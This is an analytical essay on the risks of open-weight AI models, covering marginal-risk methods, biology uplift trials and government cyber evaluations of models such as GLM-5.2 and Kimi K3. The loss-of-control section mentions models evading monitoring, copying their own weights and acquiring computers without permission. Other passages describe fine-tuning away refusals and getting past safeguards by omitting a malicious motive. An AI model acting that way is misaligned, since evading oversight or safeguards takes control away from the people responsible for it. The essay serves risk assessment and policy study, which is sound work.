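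They compared legal liability with regulation as means of enforcement. Liability is more flexible and usually less burdensome, but a victim may struggle to prove that the developer was responsible for a criminal's actions. Regulation, unlike liability, can stop a release, but it costs more to comply with and the industry may capture the regulator. They did not choose a particular mix of the two, and warned that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage over competitors.

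### Loss of control

The argument so far concerns people who misuse models. It is less clear that publishing weights worsens the danger of an AI system acting against everyone's wishes.

Controlling a system may require measures outside the model, such as monitoring it, limiting what it can connect to and shutting it down. A company can take these measures on its own servers but cannot make everyone who downloads the weights do the same, and one careless or reckless user might be enough to lose control of a system. Bengio and colleagues add that developers who build on a published model inherit its flaws, which could include an ability to evade monitoring. Seger and colleagues list models that copy their own weights or acquire computers without permission among the possible extreme risks, but call these abilities more speculative.

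Malo Bourgon, who worries about loss of control, also raised misuse in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, transcribed by openparliament.ca. He doubted the world would be stable if developers kept building more capable models with national security implications, and he asked whether a model that could help someone make an unprecedentedly powerful biological weapon should be open-source. He thought some of the groundwork for dealing with such dangers would also help with loss of control.

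The other view is that the danger lies mainly inside the leading laboratories. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 24 November 2026) argues that the biggest threat is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors until nobody can contain them. According to danielms, open-weight models are not yet intelligent enough for this and cannot work on their own for long enough, and smaller laboratories lack the computing power it requires. The leading laboratories' private models are far ahead at AI research, and danielms thinks the gap is probably widening. danielms proposes stopping frontier development, which does not require a ban on open weights, and discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models.

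Alexander reached a similar view after changing his mind. He had objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because he assumed that AI would consist of clever algorithms, and that anyone who obtained them could run a leading laboratory. But progress also turned out to need enormous computing power, so people who download a model can use it but cannot easily improve it. He also thinks that if the leading companies learn to control their systems, they will have about six months to prepare before open models catch up.

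Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk more than closed release does. Such evidence would be hard to get before a serious incident, and Z.AI has an interest in the conclusion. Published weights also help some researchers study how to keep AI under control, since they can examine a model's internals.

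The argument that open weights are not the immediate problem is persuasive for the models of late 2026 but less reassuring about later ones. If open-weight models stay some months behind closed ones, they will eventually reach whatever level makes a closed one dangerous. By then a government might be able to supervise a few laboratories, but publishing the weights would spread the same ability to people it could not supervise. Alexander's answer depends on the leading companies solving the problem first, and he says that nobody currently knows how. For now, loss of control is a stronger reason to regulate the leading laboratories than to restrict open weights. It would become a reason to restrict open weights if open models could do much of AI research, or if that research came to need far less computing power.

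### The burden of proof

At present, developers decide whether to publish weights, and Transformer notes that no shared standards guide them. In practice, then, anyone who objects has to show that a release would be dangerous. People who favour restriction think developers should instead have to show that a release is safe, because published weights cannot be recalled.

A simple calculation shows how far that reasoning goes. Suppose a developer could publish a model now, or spend a few months testing it first. Let p be the chance that publication would cause a disaster, H the cost of that disaster, q the chance that the tests would reveal the danger in time, and D the benefit that people lose through the delay. Testing first is better when

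p × q × H > D

If the disaster would cost $200 billion, the tests would catch half of all dangerous models and the delay would cost $100 million, testing is worthwhile when the probability of disaster is above one in a thousand. Never publishing is harder to justify, because people lose every benefit they could get only from published weights. If those benefits are worth $20 billion, a permanent refusal makes sense only when the probability is above one in ten. These figures are invented, but they show how the same fear can justify a delay without justifying a ban. Closed models need less proof of safety beforehand because a developer who can withdraw a model after the first sign of trouble has a better chance of limiting the harm.

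The main difficulty is that nobody knows p, so each side can choose a value that suits it. Requiring developers to prove their models safe would amount to a ban, because no test can show that a model will never help anyone do serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act too early may get stuck with rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed.

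Keeping a model closed has risks too, and some of them may also be hard to reverse. The companies' letter of July 2026, quoted in Willison's *Open letters about AI development*, warned that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a small number of them would create single points of failure. If restrictions gave a few companies lasting control over AI, lifting the rules later might not restore competition. Irreversibility therefore counts against restricting models as well as publishing them, although a government can usually repeal a rule more easily than it can recover a file from thousands of computers.

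Seger and colleagues wanted developers of highly capable models to investigate the risks and be willing not to publish if the risks outweighed the benefits, which is less than requiring proof of safety. This is a reasonable start, because the developer has the model before anyone else and can test it most easily. The developer's burden should be heavier for a model that performs well in tests of biological weapons work than for a translation model. For the great majority of models, which show no sign of such abilities, a government that wants to stop publication should have to give the reasons.

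## How much risk an open release adds

If a fraudster writes emails with an open-weight model but could have written the same emails by hand or with a closed model, publishing the weights made no difference to the victims. A government deciding whether to restrict a release therefore needs to know its marginal risk, which is how much harm the release itself would add. Peter Cihon of GitHub raised this question around the time of the Summit. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and 23 others, including Cihon, turned it into a method.

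### Marginal risk and total risk

Risk in this debate usually means expected harm, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems, uses this definition and adds that a model's risk changes with the computing power available and the conditions of use. For example, the same model is more dangerous to a hospital with outdated software than to one that installs its updates.

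Total risk, or absolute risk, is all the expected harm of a given kind from every source. Marginal risk is the difference between two totals:

marginal risk = total risk with the release − total risk without it

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds compared with the situation without it. Total risk can be high while marginal risk is low, as with email fraud, which criminals commit on a huge scale with or without a new model. A release can also double a risk that was tiny. For this reason, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, since 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5 percent more deaths from shark attacks.

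Many of the harms AI causes have little to do with open release. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice can injure people whether or not its weights are public, which may justify regulating chatbots but not keeping their weights private. The NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, built its July 2024 report on open models around this distinction. It defined marginal risks as only those that open weights add to the risks of other existing technologies, including closed models.

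### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues borrowed their method from computer security, where analysts work out who might attack a system and how. An assessor takes one kind of misuse at a time and goes through six steps:

1. Identify the threat. The assessor names the misuse, the people who might attempt it, their resources and their likely method. A lone hacker and an intelligence service would go about an attack differently.
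2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Disinformation, email fraud and attacks on power grids all came before them.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law. A filter may stop a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. An open model may only repeat what is on Wikipedia, or it may let people do something new or overwhelm a defence. The police, for example, may not have enough staff to deal with a flood of AI-made images of child abuse.
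5. Judge how easily people could defend against the new risk. Defences change too, and open models can contribute to them.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve and how quickly criminals will adapt.

Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that assessors often neglect the first step, which is to define the attacker. A model might greatly help a novice but add nothing to what a state laboratory can do, so a test result means little until the assessor says who the attacker is. Zhang wants developers to specify the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they run any tests, much as medical researchers commit to an analysis plan before a trial.

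Kapoor and colleagues applied their method to two kinds of misuse and got opposite results. The first was making sexual images of real people without their consent. People had done this with Photoshop for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images with older AI techniques, but open image models still added considerable risk. Users could fine-tune a model to depict a particular person, and once somebody posted the fine-tuned version, others needed little skill to use it. Preventing this looked hard because many of these models run on a laptop or even an iPhone, and people already had copies. The researchers thought authorities could still act against models made specifically for this purpose and against the spread of the images.

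The other case was finding flaws in software automatically. Hackers already had tools for this, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models instead. Keeping the models closed would not obviously have helped, since honest security staff also look for flaws and a provider would struggle to tell them from criminals. Companies could also use the models to find and repair flaws in their own software. The researchers therefore judged the marginal risk to be low.

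This second judgement concerned the models of early 2024. It rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, pay to use them, and not lose ground to attackers as models improved. These assumptions now look less reliable. Zhang reports that in early polling, experts increasingly thought the balance might favour attackers, at least in the short term.

The researchers also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though their findings may still be right. Such gaps explain some of the disagreements in the field. One group had found that open models give accurate information about viruses that could cause pandemics, and another had pointed out that the internet does too. Both could be right, because the first group had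 not compared the models with the internet.

As with GPT-2, a lack of evidence does not show that the risk is small. Several of Kapoor's co-authors worked for organisations that publish, host or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla.ai, though their conclusion about intimate images was inconvenient for those organisations.

### A worked example

A simple formula puts the fourth step into numbers:

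added expected harm = attempts × rise in the chance of success × harm per success

The figures in this example and those that follow are invented. Suppose criminals make 40 serious attempts a year to paralyse a large company's computers and demand money. One percent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs £500 million. If a newly published model raises the success rate to 1.2 percent, it leads to 40 × 0.002 = 0.08 extra successes a year, or one every twelve and a half years. The added expected harm is 0.08 × £500 million = £40 million a year.

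Total risk rises from £200 million a year before the release to £240 million a year afterwards. People can make the release sound frightening by saying that it raises the risk by 20 percent, or harmless by saying that it raises the chance of success by a fifth of a percentage point.

The example holds the number of attempts constant, but more people may try if the model is easy to use. If attempts rise from 40 to 60 a year, the expected number of successes goes from 0.4 to 0.72, and the added harm is £160 million, four times as much. This probably matters most for crimes such as faking intimate images, where lack of skill used to put people off. The release may also help defenders. If companies use the new model to repair their systems and the success rate falls to 0.9 percent, with still 40 attempts, the release prevents £20 million of harm a year.

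Suppose a successful biological attack would do £200 billion of damage, and two groups a year attempt one. If a new model raises each group's chance of success from 0.01 percent to 0.06 percent, it adds 2 × 0.0005 = 0.001 expected successes a year, or one every thousand years on average. The added expected harm is £200 million a year, five times the £40 million from extortion, even though an attack will almost certainly not succeed in any given year.

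Rare catastrophes can therefore dominate the calculation, and they are also the hardest part to check. In the extortion example, one attack succeeds every two and a half years even without the model, so an analyst has past cases to work from. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes estimating such a baseline from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert advice before estimating what a language model adds. But in the biological example the baseline is one success in 5,000 years, so no record of past attacks could show how much the model raises the chance of success. If the increase were a tenth as large as assumed, the added harm would be £20 million a year, and if it were ten times as large, £2 billion.

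According to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the NTIA wrote that quantifying the marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even if someone could perfectly predict what future models could do. The agency recommended collecting more evidence first.

### Choosing the baseline

The marginal risk of an open release depends on what people would use without it. Suppose the extortionists succeed 1 percent of the time with a web search engine, 1.1 percent with a closed model whose safeguards they sometimes defeat, 1.15 percent with an open model from last year, and 1.2 percent with the new open model. The release then adds 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 percentage points to their success rate, depending on which of the other three they would have used.

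| Baseline | Success rate without the release | Added harm per year | Useful for deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 1% | £40 million | How far AI has raised the risk overall |
| Guarded closed model | 1.1% | £20 million | Whether to publish the weights or offer the model through an API |
| Earlier open model | 1.15% | £10 million | Whether one more open release makes matters worse |

Web search is a fairly stable baseline. But measuring a single release against it overstates the added risk, because the result includes help that criminals could already get from other models.

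For a developer choosing whether to offer a model through an API or as a download, the natural comparison is with a closed model. The added risk then depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work. Publishing the weights adds little risk if criminals can easily get round those safeguards, and more if the provider quickly bans the criminals. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed release is safe.

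An earlier open model is the most realistic baseline for a single release decision, but relying on that baseline repeatedly is the most dangerous choice. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new language model with other models may be more useful than comparing it with the web, but calls it "bad risk management policy" for developers to justify an open release by comparing it with their previous one. Nobody can withdraw a published model, so each release raises the baseline for the next, and the baseline is unlikely to fall unless defences improve.

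Developers could go further and compare a release with models that do not exist yet. If a competitor is certain to publish an equally capable model in three months, publishing now adds only three months of harm. With web search as the baseline, that is £10 million in total rather than £40 million every year. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that every company could then behave recklessly because it expected its competitors to.

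Some companies already use their competitors as a baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examined the published safety policies of thirteen organisations and found that at least six referred to the idea, openly or by implication. Anthropic's policy at the time said the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because the extra risk would be small. OpenAI's policy had a similar clause but also required the company to confirm the facts, admit the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

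Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI could not imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They also doubted that the total risk would stay the same. For misuse, the risk would stay the same only if criminals knew about the competitor's less guarded model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using both models together. Criminals may stay with the model they know. For accidents, a second model that sometimes encourages suicidal users puts more people in danger, however many the first has already harmed.

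These objections apply to open releases as well. A developer that says "people can already download something just as good" may be right, but it should show that the people it worries about have the other model and can run it. No single baseline is correct for every purpose. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that the major developers were inconsistent about which baseline they were using, and recommended that they state which one they use. It would be better still to report both the risk a release adds to what is available today and the risk compared with a fixed date such as 2023.

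### Small increases and a large total

Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a substantial rise in total risk, even if each one seems acceptable. For example, if ten open releases each add 5 percent to the risk that existed just before them, together they raise it by about 63 percent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), and the £200 million a year in the extortion example becomes about £326 million. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that when developers use different and shifting baselines, total risk may rise across the whole industry without anyone detecting it.

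David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Canadian institute Mila, rejects marginal risk as a measure altogether in *marginal risk is bs*. He compares AI developers to a badly run virus laboratory with a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic. The laboratory's conduct would be no more acceptable if another laboratory were just as careless. He also points out that a developer can make any marginal risk look small by dividing the same progress into smaller steps, and that ten companies each adding a 1 percent risk per month together add about 10 percent.

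A reader replied to Krueger with a calculation about the most extreme case, AI that could kill everyone. Suppose each of three developers has an 80 percent chance of building such a system, and whichever succeeds first has only a 10 percent chance of having made it safe. The probability of disaster is then (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9, or 89.28 percent. With only two developers it would be 86.4 percent, so the third adds 2.88 percentage points.

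The reader used this to show that Krueger had overstated each company's share, and Krueger agreed that his estimate had been too simple. But the calculation also supports his main complaint. Each of the three developers can truthfully say that it adds only 2.88 points to the risk from the other two. Those contributions sum to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total risk, so if every developer counts only what it adds to the others' risk, most of the total is assigned to no one.

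Courts have met a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mining company can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Courts in some countries would hold all five liable.

One defence of measuring marginal risk is that the alternative, estimating total risk, is usually worse. Catastrophes are so rare that nobody can estimate their total risk with much confidence, but researchers can often tell whether one tool helps an attacker more than another. Williams and colleagues criticise competitor baselines but think that measuring marginal risk is generally sensible, and they note that the nuclear and transport industries do it too. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) make a related point in *MARIA* about organisations that want to replace an existing process with AI.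 Often nobody knows how frequently the old process goes wrong, because the results come late or cost too much to check, but it may still be possible to compare it with the AI.

The compounding argument's figure of 63 percent also depends on an unstated condition, that each release adds 5 percent to the risk from everything available before it, including the earlier releases. If ten developers publish equally capable models, and each finds that its own adds 5 percent compared with web search, the total may rise by little more than 5 percent, because criminals need only one of them. Adding up marginal risks without checking the baseline can exaggerate the danger as easily as hide it. Defences may also improve between releases, which would lower the starting risk for the next one.

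These replies justify measuring marginal risk, but not approving a release only because its marginal risk is small. The obvious remedy for compounding is to track total risk as well. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether the combined growth in abilities should change the threshold for release. Krueger mentions a limit on how fast risk may rise, though he had not seen anyone propose one.

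Another option is to cap the total risk. *CENTRY* suggests a "risk budget" for the components of a single AI system, and a government could in principle set one for a whole series of releases. In the extortion example, a budget of £300 million a year would allow eight releases that each add 5 percent, bringing the total to about £295 million. A ninth would exceed the limit, though it too would add only 5 percent, and its developer could fairly complain that earlier companies had used up the budget. A fixed limit also wouldn't restrain developers in other countries. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, acknowledges that comparing only with the current situation can lead to "risk creep", but says that a fixed standard could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

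### Harms that nobody has listed

The six steps work only for threats that somebody has already thought of. Kapoor and colleagues admitted that their method did not cover "unknown unknowns", and they deliberately left out scenarios in which AI takes over. The method also suits loss of control poorly because, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes, such scenarios have no real baseline rate from before AI.

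Open release also makes new kinds of misuse harder to discover. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that researchers struggle to track where open-weight models spread and how people use them, which makes it hard to compare the models' harms and benefits. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone, but download counts do not show how people used it.

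A comparison made on the day of release can also go out of date. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any important change to a model's training, design, the tools it can use or the way it is released. Repeat tests cover the developer's own later versions but not the changes other people make to their copies, which is another reason for testers to fine-tune the model themselves before release.

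An assessor could add a margin for unknown misuse, but there is no good way to choose its size. A margin of zero is almost certainly too low, since people usually find unexpected uses for a general tool. A very large margin would rule out every release, even of harmless models. It makes sense to use a smaller margin for a model that resembles many already in use, and a larger one for a model with much greater abilities than any earlier open model, because people have had no chance to see how such a model could be misused.

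Some of the unexpected uses will be good. Kapoor and colleagues warned that their method does not weigh the marginal benefits of a release against its marginal risks, or count what people lose when a developer decides not to publish. In the extortion example, the release that adds £40 million a year in expected harm might also save hospitals £100 million, or nothing, and the formula's result would be the same.

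## What tests and incidents show about misuse

To estimate the marginal risk of a release, an assessor needs evidence of how much the model would help an attacker. Most of this evidence concerns biological weapons and hacking, and Zhang describes three ways to gather it. In an automated test, the model answers questions or attacks a practice computer network by itself. In red-teaming, specialists pose as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. In an uplift trial, researchers give one group of people the model and another group only the internet, then compare how well they do. Uplift trials come closest to measuring added risk, but they are slow and expensive, so few exist, and their results usually cover models that are already out of date.

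### Biology: the early studies

In October 2023, shortly before the Summit, Anjali Gopal and others published the results of an event at which people posing as bioterrorists questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The ordinary version usually refused. The version without safeguards gave some participants nearly all the key information needed to obtain a pandemic virus. But the study had no comparison group that used only the internet.

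Two studies from early 2024 compared how people performed with and without a language model. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 made their answers at most slightly more accurate than the internet alone did. The improvement was not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced it. The think tank RAND had teams plan attacks with and without a language model and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were.

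These results were reassuring about the models of the time, but they are now mostly of historical interest. Both studies evaluated written answers and plans, and they used models far weaker than the open-weight models of 2026. Trials of this size could also have missed a moderate effect.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers usually test how often a model refuses harmful requests, but an attacker with the weights can retrain it. They imagined an attacker who had skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not have built such a model from scratch.

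The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it on biology questions and searching the web, and had it look for errors they had planted in laboratory instructions. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text.

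Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse overall in both fields than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. In biology, it beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and lost on the other three. The two were about equal on tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Human experts were better than gpt-oss at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. Among open-weight models, gpt-oss was generally the best at biology, though often by a small margin. It scored three to five points more than DeepSeek's R1 on the SecureBio tests. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities people could already download, and released it.

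Testing a retrained model is much more informative than counting refusals. But Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the competing open-weight models in the same way, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added. Their comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it sounds, because although OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its threshold for "High" biological risk, it was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer closed product, as having reached it. gpt-oss was only a little weaker than the models OpenAI thought needed extra protection.

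### Trials with novices

The largest trial of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group had the internet, and the other also had the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Over 39 four-hour sessions, they worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each person was in.

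Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three central tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in keeping cells alive and growing, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, but even this narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

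The trial was too small for tasks this hard. The researchers had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and about 40 percent of the AI group to finish. At the completion rate they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely, but a modest one is still quite possible. It also did not test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

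Participants in both groups said that YouTube had helped them most, more than any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells apparently taught them things that written instructions did not. The models often gave them the wrong genetic sequences and chemicals for a DNA assembly task.

AI helped novices much more with work they could do on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people on eight groups of difficult biology problems, and some had up to 13 hours for a task. Accuracy was about 5 percent for novices with only the internet and just over 17 percent for those with AI, or roughly three and a half times as high. The researchers report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

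The novices with AI did better than experts on three of the four sets of problems that both groups attempted. On a test of practical virology, for example, the novices scored 27.7 percent and the experts 22.2 percent. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, which means many of the novices got less out of the models than they could have.

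The results of the two trials are compatible. Laboratory work requires both knowledge and practical skill, and AI has so far helped more with the knowledge. Written tests therefore probably overstate the danger from a beginner working alone, but they may be a better guide to the danger from someone who already has the practical skills.

Both trials relied mainly on closed models, so neither measured what open release adds. Hong and colleagues used versions without the separate programs that block dangerous conversations, so their results are a reasonable guide to an open-weight model of similar ability. In the other trial, 89.6 percent of the AI users showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues took this as a reason for stronger protection. It also implies that publishing an equally capable model in mid-2025 might have added little, since people could already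 get the same help from closed models. Several developers strengthened their safeguards during 2025, so open release may add more now.

One small recent trial did use an open-weight model, Kimi K3, as its baseline. Before releasing a model called Beam, its developers had novices use Beam or Kimi K3 to write plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the plans written with Beam were less useful. This is the right comparison for a developer who wants to know what its release would add to Kimi K3. But the difference was not statistically significant, and the trial covered only one virus and involved no laboratory work.

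There is less evidence on the biological abilities of the newest open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a test by the non-profit SaferAI, which found Z.AI's GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in biology and hacking. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also asked the model sensitive biology questions. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 answered more of them than American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI checked the answers for detail but not for correctness.

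### Hacking: the British study of July 2026

Researchers can test hacking far more directly than biological attacks, because a model can break into a practice network without hurting anyone. The fullest comparison of open and closed models is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). It examined GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

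The first part had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Eighteen needed only a general technical background, while the hardest eight needed ten or more years of experience in security. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

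The second part, called "The Last Ones", was a simulated attack on a company. The model starts with access to a network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps in sequence to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when new.

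AISI concluded that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. It trusted the short tasks more than the simulated networks because it had many tasks and only a few networks. When a model got stuck in the long attack, the researchers could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or had lost track of its plan.

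The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, the average costs were:

| Pair of models | Closed model, per task | Open-weight model, per task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

A full run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus, but V4-Pro usually stalled early, and repeated attempts are useful only if some succeed. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and someone who rents or buys hardware to run a model would pay a different amount.

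Safeguards hardly affected the tests. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the researchers asked again. They made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. A company with competent defenders would be harder to attack than the test network, which had no security staff or defensive software, and where models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

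### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in American tests

CAISI reached a similar result for GLM-5.2 with different tests. It found the model equal in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and in general ability to GPT-5.2, which is six months older. Results can vary greatly between tests. On high-school mathematics contests, GLM-5.2 was about as good as the best American models. Z.AI had placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on CAISI's private programming test it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. Private tests are a better guide because developers can train on public ones, sometimes by accident.

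CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but never refused when given ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software without a stated bad purpose. An attacker would hardly need to remove the model's safeguards, because they could avoid refusals by leaving out the motive.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, and the UK and US governments tested it together before its weights were public. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model tries to build the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The most serious result is an attack that makes the target run any code the attacker wants, and K3 never achieved it. The best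 closed models did this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

In "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven out of ten. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first closed model to complete the attack. K3, an open-weight model, did so about three months later. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once somebody had given it access.

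### Tests from the last two months

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 after removing hacking material from its training data. Constantin reports that the released model solved 81 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of attacking real software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material and 33.3 percent for the earlier K3. Removing the material therefore lowered the score by less than ten points, while the rest of the new training raised it by about 57. Moonshot also reported that DeepSeek's competing open-weight model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 percent, higher than K3.1 Pro.

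AISI had meanwhile built harder simulated networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares Kimi with Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three of them. In one, "Doing Life", every machine runs antivirus software, and the network blocks weaker ways of logging in. Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). With so few attempts, a difference of one is no evidence that Kimi is better. A successful run cost about $42, according to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026). Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards turned off for the test, while Kimi ran as Moonshot offers it to customers and did not refuse any requests.

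Neither model completed Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network, which has stronger security and no planted way in. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that these two closed models broke into it in every completed run, also with safeguards off. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Open-weight models can now do what the best closed models did in June, but closed models have since become much more capable.

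### The capability lag

Researchers measure the capability lag by finding when a closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. The result depends on the tests they use and on whether they count from the day a model appears online or the day its weights become public. Epoch AI, an American research institute, publishes lag estimates for hacking and general ability. Its latest hacking estimate is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

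| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking, simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, to the release of the weights |
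| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Leading models | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading models | 4 months |

The lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and the middle of 2026. Much of the catching up came after November 2025, when CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model, was only modestly better at hacking than DeepSeek V3.1. AISI judges that the lag has been roughly stable since July. The lag in general capability has not shrunk. Epoch's two estimates of it differ by a month, which is too little to show that it has grown.

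The danger from open-weight models can grow even if they stay the same number of months behind closed models, because when closed models improve quickly, open-weight models do too. No open-weight model could complete "The Last Ones" in the spring of 2026, but one could by the end of July. The lag matters for planning, but the capabilities of the models anyone can now download matter more to potential victims.

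The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to use closed models to find and repair flaws before open models catch up. If the lag is five months, a company that repairs its systems within six weeks finishes well before then, but a hospital that replaces its equipment once a year stays exposed for up to seven months.

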